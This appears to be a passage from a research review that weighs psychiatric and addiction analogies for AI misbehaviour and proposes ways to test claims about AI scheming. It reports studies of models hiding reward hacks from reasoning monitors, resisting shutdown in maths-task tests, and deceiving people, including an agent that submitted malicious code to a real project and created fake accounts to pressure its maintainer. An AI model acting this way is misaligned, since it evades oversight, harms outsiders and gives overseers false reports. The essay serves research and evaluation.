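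Inoculation can also leave some of the problem behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same insult and then gave it harmless instructions, such as to be "a direct, honest assistant". Some of these instructions led to misaligned answers, though they had not done so in the original model. In another experiment, the researchers added 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography to a larger set of ordinary examples. Models trained this way called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Models that had also been told in training to "adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so until the researchers repeated that instruction, and then nearly all the answers named Hitler. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, led many answers to name him. An association with the wording can explain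 why a ban on playing characters would have this effect, but a protected self-image can't.

How much misalignment remains after the remedy depends partly on the training method. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the training instruction made 11.6% of its answers to other questions misaligned. When it learned from another model's wrong answers, the figure was 21.6%. Models in reinforcement learning also learn from their own attempts, so the remedy may leave less of this misalignment in them.

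Ordinary corrective training has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but about ten times as many (0.41%) when it had to format its answer like code. This resembles a patient who stays off drugs in the clinic but relapses on returning to the place where he used to take them. Any learner that ties a behaviour to its surroundings would do the same, so the likeness isn't specific to addiction. Still, the result means developers should test a remedy in the setting where the model learned the bad behaviour.

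### Penalising an admission

Patients often hide drug use when they expect to lose a prescription, a job or their children for admitting it. A clinician might therefore warn developers not to penalise a model for admitting that it took a shortcut. An accident at Google suggests that the warning is right.

Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty meant for shortcuts had mistakenly also applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention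 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring system had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

The 61% fall is in the use of suspicious words, not in the number of hacks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26% rise applies to their number. Then the model left 11 hacks unmentioned at the start and 46 out of 126 at the end, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the model by searching for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

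Ordinary optimisation predicts this pattern without any comparison to patients. Suppose that half of a model's attempts are honest, 40% are hacks that it mentions and 10% are hacks that it doesn't. An honest attempt scores 0.4 and a hack scores 1, but a penalty can lower the score of a mentioned hack to 0.3. A simple rule for one round of training is

new share = old share × (1 + score − average score)

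| | Share before | After a round with no penalty | After a round with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 50% | 35% | 49% |
| Hack, mentioned | 40% | 52% | 35% |
| Hack, not mentioned | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Share of hacks not mentioned | 20% | 20% | 31% |

With the penalty, mentioned hacks become rarer and unmentioned ones more common, and the total rises slightly, from 50% to 51%. The calculation involves no fear, shame or intention to deceive. Without the penalty, the share of hacks that go unmentioned doesn't change, but the total rises to 65%, so the penalty has some benefit. Researchers are starting to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for working out which of them make a trait more common.

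The human comparison would add something if the model concealed its shortcuts selectively, as a patient may tell a friend what he hides from his doctor. To test this, a developer could use documents to teach one copy of the trained model that graders read its reasoning, and another copy that they don't. If only the first copy leaves its shortcuts out of its reasoning, the model is doing something like hiding. If both leave them out, training has probably just made certain words rarer.

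Clinicians would suggest making honesty safer, and the same remedy makes sense for models, since a model will mention its shortcuts more often if doing so scores well. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* describes a more direct method, training models to acknowledge reward hacking in their reasoning, which cut undetected hacking from 88% to 6%. This makes the shortcuts easier to detect but does not stop models from taking them.

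### Therapies proposed for AI

Researchers have tried relaxation texts more directly than any other therapy. The texts lowered GPT-4's anxiety score, but other models could predict the drop from the texts alone. Schulz and Scheuber point out that in Wekenborg and colleagues' data, a mindfulness exercise also lowered the ratings of models that had read nothing upsetting, by more than half. This is a reason to doubt the ratings themselves. For the comparison to hold, the upsetting text would have to produce a state that affects what the model does, and relaxation would have to relieve that state. Claude's emotion features do influence how often it cheats, so a developer could test whether a calming text reduces cheating after a run of failures. The calming text would have to reduce cheating more than a neutral text of the same length, and more than a sentence saying that an honest failure is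 acceptable.

In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients learn to notice a thought such as "I always fail", check it against the evidence and act on a more accurate one. This method could work for a model only if the thoughts it writes down help to cause its actions, and if the corrected thoughts last. The two pilot studies that Schulz and Scheuber examine most closely used relaxation and mindfulness texts, so they don't test this method. Google's accident is a reason for caution, because rewarding a model for healthy-sounding thoughts may change the thoughts without changing its behaviour. A fair trial would count the shortcuts the model takes in a new conversation, regardless of how sensible its reasoning sounds.

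Doctors sometimes give heroin users methadone, which causes less euphoria and binds more tightly to the same receptors, so that heroin taken afterwards has little effect. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner wonder whether developers could similarly replace an AI system's dangerous goal with a less harmful one, but they report no trial. For this to work, the system would need a lasting drive that the substitute satisfies. A model that seeks reward might be a suitable case, since the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise to be honest once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. But an honest way to earn reward doesn't block a dishonest one that earns as much, in the way that methadone blunts the effect of heroin.

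Motivational interviewing depends on the patient having values that conflict with his drug use. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think that giving an AI system values such as love and honesty would amount to solving the alignment problem, leaving little for an interview to fix. That may be too pessimistic for language models, which might already have honest tendencies that an interview could strengthen. But in AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, so many of them may have no such conflict to discuss. Researchers could test the method by asking a model to choose its most important values and explain how cheating fits with them, then giving it a task with an easy shortcut. An identical copy would get the same task with only a plain rule against cheating, to check whether the interview reduces cheating more than the rule does.

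Peer groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous offer role models and people to answer to. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest an AI counterpart in which several systems watch each other for signs of misalignment, though they note that most of the systems, or the group as a whole, would have to be aligned most of the time. The closest thing to a trial is the coders' review of each other's work, which did not reliably help. Peers can also make matters worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack. Addiction clinicians would recognise this danger, since they try to move patients out of a drug culture and into a culture of recovery. For a group of models to work like a good recovery group, an agent would have to behave better because others hold it to account, not only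 because they catch its mistakes.

### What developers can do that doctors can't

Copying a model makes the two-part test quite easy to run, because trying the plausible remedy that ought to fail takes only another copy. A developer can also try ten remedies on separate copies, so that none affects the others, and delete the copies that turn out badly.

Some therapies are pointless for an AI system that can be reset. Starting a new conversation removes the whole effect of an upsetting story, and no relaxation exercise can do better. Therapy could help only when the change is in the weights, or when the system has to keep its context because it is in the middle of a long job.

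Changing the weights allows remedies that have no counterpart in medicine. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, address the problem that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their method instead directs what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of weights, which the developers remove after training. In experiments with only small models and simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. A doctor can't confine what a patient learns from taking drugs to one part of the brain and then remove that part, so someone who looked only at clinical remedies would be unlikely to think of this one.

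On the other hand, a patient can help with his own treatment. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner write that nobody stays sober for long without wanting to. A patient who leaves the clinic has to keep his appointments, take his tablets and avoid his old friends, which no doctor can do for him. A model has much less to do, because its developer carries out the retraining and the new weights stay in place whether or not the model would have agreed to them. Therapies that work by strengthening a patient's wish to recover may therefore have nothing to act on in a model, and a developer may not need them.

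A model's opposition to an edit might matter more than its consent. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that editing an AI system's motives requires either its cooperation or tight restrictions on what it can do, like those on a locked ward. Developers can edit the weights of current models without their consent. But a model that aimed to keep its goals could behave well in tests of whether the edit worked, so the developer would need tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

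A model can write that it wants to stop cheating, as many people in its training text have written about their own habits. To test whether such a statement affects its behavior, a developer could train one copy to express the wish convincingly and another to write equally long passages about cooking, then return both to tasks that reward cheating. If both resume cheating equally quickly, learning to express the wish made no difference.

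## Reporting no more than the evidence supports

If a model writes that it wants to stop cheating, reporting that it does want to stop goes beyond the evidence. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that AI research often makes this kind of leap. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares their field's studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

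### What Terrace found when he counted

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as a new phrase for a new thing, though nobody had worked out how often such a pair would turn up by chance. Suppose Washoe made 100 pairs of signs a day, picking at random from her 132. There are 132 × 132 = 17,424 possible pairs, so each would come up about twice a year. Many pairs would look clever in the right situation, and an observer who wrote down only those would soon have many examples.

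The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to Africa as an interpreter. But he also recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed the trainers prompting Nim, without realising it, to make the signs that suited the situation. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and no grammar, beginning "give orange me give eat orange me" and continuing in the same way. Terrace proposed the duller explanation that Nim signed more or less at random for things he wanted until somebody gave them to him. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders withdrew from the field.

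Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. One of the best-known anecdotes comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes the model deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Other studies lack a control or a stated rival explanation. In one, models played chess against a strong program, and o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Rewriting the board is fairly clearly cheating, but the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the more alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert and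 then learns that another is better. If its choices vary just as much with desserts, the alarming result may show only how models handle contradictory instructions.

### Testing the comparison with apes

Comparing research on AI scheming with the ape language studies is itself an analogy, so it should pass the same tests as the others. It can support only a narrow conclusion. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the published evidence does not show whether current models scheme, and they do not claim that models never will. In both fields, researchers expected a striking result, picked out striking cases and did not check what else could produce them. In the ape studies, these habits led researchers to mistake the effects of prompting and chance for language. The same habits could mislead researchers on any subject, so the comparison does not depend on models being like chimpanzees.

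A chimpanzee's abilities stay much the same, whereas models improve every few months, and Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison fails on this point. We therefore cannot infer from the failure of ape language that scheming will also come to nothing, but a scheming study that lacked a control is still flawed. AI researchers also have an advantage because a prompt is text that other people can read, change and run again, whereas Nim's trainers gave cues with their hands and faces that nobody noticed at the time.

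History also has examples that point the other way. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani found that bats blundered into things when he blocked their ears, but most zoologists dismissed the idea that bats find their way by hearing until experiments around 1940 confirmed it. A defender of scheming research could cite the bats as easily as its critics cite the apes. The faults in the chess study don't depend on the ape story, which is a good warning but not evidence about models.

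### Three kinds of claim

Gupta and colleagues suggest checking a report more directly by asking whether each claim is about what a model does, what that behaviour causes, or why the behaviour happens.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | A measurable definition, checked scoring and repeated runs | Monitoring, further study, telling users about the fault |
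| What that causes downstream | The same harmful effect across realistic prompts, users and settings | Limits on deployment, outside regulation |
| Why it happens | An experiment that changes the supposed cause, and tests of rival explanations | A safety case that has to hold in new conditions |

Researchers don't have to establish these claims in order. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of activity that occurred in several models when they refused harmful requests. When the researchers removed this pattern, the models stopped refusing, but their scores on general tests hardly changed. This is good evidence about why the models refuse, although the experiment did not measure how refusals affect users.

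Gupta and colleagues offer the matching decisions only as a guide, because the right standard also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

Even a claim about what a model does can be wrong. Changing the judge or threshold can more than triple the measured rate of emergent misalignment. Gupta and colleagues also checked DeceptionBench, a set of deception tests whose scoring reportedly agreed with human raters 97.1% of the time. In 18% of its scenarios, they could not find the facts needed to decide whether an answer was false.

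### Rewriting one sentence

Someone might write "the model lied because it was desperate" about an agent that had to summarise a file but could not download it. The numbers below are invented.

If the researchers have only counted what the agent did, they could write, "In 62 of 200 runs, the agent reported that it had read the file, although its log showed that every download had failed." The rate is 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 38%. This wording avoids "lied" because the agent might have lost track of the failed downloads. Summerfield and colleagues point out that deception requires a system to mislead somebody while keeping an accurate record of the truth. "Lied" would be easier to defend if the agent had noted the failure in its reasoning just before writing the report.

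To make a claim about downstream effects, researchers need to study people who read the reports. They might then write, "Of 50 people who received a false report, 41 passed the invented summary on to a client, and the result was similar for other files and wordings." A company could reasonably restrict the agent on this evidence without knowing anything about desperation.

For a claim about the cause, researchers might write: "Weakening the activity pattern we call desperation cut false reports from 31% to 12%, and the agent did its other work as well as before. Weakening random patterns of the same size had no effect." This result would support most of what "because" meant in the original sentence. But the pattern's name is only an interpretation, so the result would not show that the agent felt desperate. To claim that repeated failures set off the pattern, they would have to vary the number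 of failures and keep everything else the same.

### Models that resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown that would interrupt their work. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model typed a command to get each maths problem in a series. The third problem came with a message that the next use of the command would shut the machine down before the model could hand in its answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

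| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

The measure counted anything except typing the command straight away as a failure to comply, even listing the files or handing in answers early. So Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it resisted shutdown in all the other runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions.

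Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive. When Gemini did not comply, its reasoning referred to a need to finish the maths or save its work. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with an advance warning, the reasoning also included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers do not rule out a mild preference for staying on. A result of 0 in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and a differently built test might bring the resistance back.

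Palisade's researchers replied that they had never blamed a survival drive. Like DeepMind's researchers, they think models resist shutdown mainly to finish the task. But in Palisade's tests, some models still resisted when shutdown was given top priority. When DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings, they worked less well than its own.

Palisade also pointed out that someone who tries enough wordings of a prompt can probably find one that removes any given behaviour, and perhaps one that produces it, so readers need to know how long the search took. Palisade says it found the shutdown result on about its second attempt, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of searching.

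Blaming ambiguous instructions when a model doesn't allow a shutdown is also an interpretation. An instruction to allow a shutdown is fairly clear, yet Gemini did not comply at once in 16% of the runs that included it. Giving shutdown top priority removes any doubt about the instructions, but it could also outweigh a strong tendency to finish tasks, so it should work under either explanation. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by pausing some copies when the shutdown message arrives and asking them which instruction takes priority. If nearly all of them answer "the shutdown", while other copies look for a way round it, doubt about the instructions is not the main cause.

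One reader of DeepMind's post objected that safety theorists have long predicted that a system would resist shutdown to finish a task. Self-preservation is one of Bostrom's instrumental values, so a system can pursue it without a separate wish to live. A DeepMind researcher answered that a goal that a user sets and can override with a sentence is much less dangerous than one the model carries between conversations. A simulated maths quiz can't settle their disagreement about how much danger the behaviour indicates.

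### An attack on a real programmer

The UK institute compared a model's answers with its actions after an incident in the institute's own tests. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

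In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", so perhaps it took them for characters in the exercise. In its first account of the incident, UK AISI wrote that it was not yet certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported the incident under a headline about agents going "rogue". That word suggests a motive that nobody had established, though "deception" describes the fake accounts quite well.

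In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model acted as it did because it thought the situation was fictional. They returned to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. Models on long tasks regularly replace their earlier context with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

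It took about four edits for the model to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Evidence that the maintainer was real did not make attacks rarer, which counts against the explanation that the model attacked because it thought he was fictional. The result is not decisive, because the model may have disbelieved the summary while it worked. It often stated that the maintainer was simulated, but gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep.

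Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model Järviniemi and colleagues tested, including less capable ones, and all the invalid reasons favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology for arguing towards the conclusion one wants. They suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but call their evidence for this indirect because they lacked details of the training.

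A more mundane explanation is that models do much of their training in simulated settings and so tend to judge a situation simulated whatever the task requires. An experimenter could reverse the incentive by giving the agent a task it is allowed to finish only if the maintainer is real, such as paying him for reporting a bug. A motivated reasoner should then give poor reasons for believing he is real, while a model with a general tendency to judge situations simulated should still doubt it.

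The researchers also built 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 8% or less for the other six models. Three newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the newer models are better aligned. They advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Testers can follow this advice without knowing why Mythos 5 attacked.

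### Speaking before the evidence is complete

Waiting for proof can be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence held up regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was clear. Human-like misbehaviour in AI may be especially easy to neglect because it is new and hard to measure.

People can act on weak evidence without describing it as strong. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. The safeguard is worth buying if pL is greater than C. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, this holds for any probability above 0.1%, so a developer could install the safeguard after one odd transcript and still report that the danger is probably not real. Exaggerating p does harm when money is short. A developer might be able to afford to deal with only one of two equally serious risks, the first with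 a probability of 1% and the second 5%. If a vivid story convinces everyone that the first has a probability of 20%, the developer may choose the wrong one.

Summerfield and colleagues add that judging evidence by how much is at stake encourages groupthink and damages the field's credibility. Their argument is mostly persuasive, but cautious wording can mislead too, because readers can easily take "no strong evidence of sabotage" to mean "safe". Authors can prevent this by stating what their test could have detected. For instance, twenty runs without sabotage are compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 14%.

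Ordinary words such as "deception" are also useful because they alert policymakers to a risk that a technical description might hide, and they help researchers decide what to look for. Gupta and colleagues would keep such words but have each study define them. For example, a study could define deception as making false statements that increase reward while the model has access to the correct information. If another study used a different definition, readers would know that the two results are not comparable.

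Exploratory work is valuable because someone has to notice a behaviour before anyone can design a proper test of it. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a study of a fast-changing model could be much less useful if researchers waited for every control, but they think the field now puts too much weight on speed. They compare a single transcript to one bad call by a tennis player, who says a good serve was out. We can't know from one bad call whether the player cheated or made a mistake, but it is a reason to watch the next few games.

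Gupta and colleagues ask only that authors label exploratory work as exploratory, but such labels can get lost when others cite the work. Apollo Research opened a note on whether a Claude model recognises tests by warning that the analysis was less rigorous than a published paper, and the note was soon widely cited. People are less likely to leave out a limitation if it is in the same sentence as the result. Few comparisons with psychiatry have got beyond the exploratory stage, since none of the 43 audited studies met the standard for ruling out other explanations.

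### What clinical labels do to readers

Clinical words need extra care because they also describe patients. In 2010 John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff gave more than 500 clinicians a description of a man with a drug problem. In half the copies he was a "substance abuser", and in the other half he had a "substance use disorder". Clinicians who read "abuser" were more inclined to blame him and to favour punishment. In 2013 Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener combined the results of many experiments on biological explanations of mental disorder. People given these explanations blamed patients less but were more pessimistic about their recovery.

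These experiments were about people, and comparable evidence on labels for machines seems to be lacking. A label might excuse developers by suggesting that a model has fallen ill, when they rewarded the behaviour in training. But it could also lead people to blame developers more, since people usually hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product.

A label might also lead people to think that a model suffers, as the headline about "real gambling addiction" in the slot-machine study may have done. Labels could harm patients too. Calling a model "psychopathic" because it recommends robbing banks and enslaving humanity links a condition that real people have to cartoonish villainy, and the public already overestimates how dangerous people with mental disorders are.

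An experimenter could give three groups of readers the same incident. One group would get a plain description, another the description with a clinical label, and the third the label with a statement that it is only an analogy. All three would then say whether the system suffers, who is responsible for the harm, and how willing they would be to work with someone who has the condition. The third group's answers would show whether disclaimers like the one in *Psychopathia Machinalis* reduce the label's effect. Until somebody runs such a test, a plain description such as "kept betting after losses" is the safer choice, and it is often no longer than the label.

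### A checklist for authors and reviewers

These checks combine the recommendations of Gupta and colleagues and Summerfield and colleagues with the lessons of the two disputed cases.

1. State whether each main claim is about what the model does, what that causes, or why it happens.
2. Define every human term by something an observer can measure, and say what the definition excludes.
3. Next to any striking transcript, give the number of runs, the rate and its uncertainty.
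4. Publish the prompts, and say how many you tried before the behaviour appeared.
5. List two to five duller explanations, such as conflicting instructions, role-play or lost ability, and report which of them your tests left standing.
6. Include cases that look like the behaviour but should not count, such as sarcasm in a test for deception.
7. Check a sample of the automatic scores by hand.
8. If you claim an effect on people, test it on people.
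9. If you claim a cause, change it and check that the behaviour changes as you predicted, and that unrelated behaviour changes less.
10. Compare what the model says about its behaviour with what it does.
11. If the work is exploratory, say so in the sentence that gives the result.
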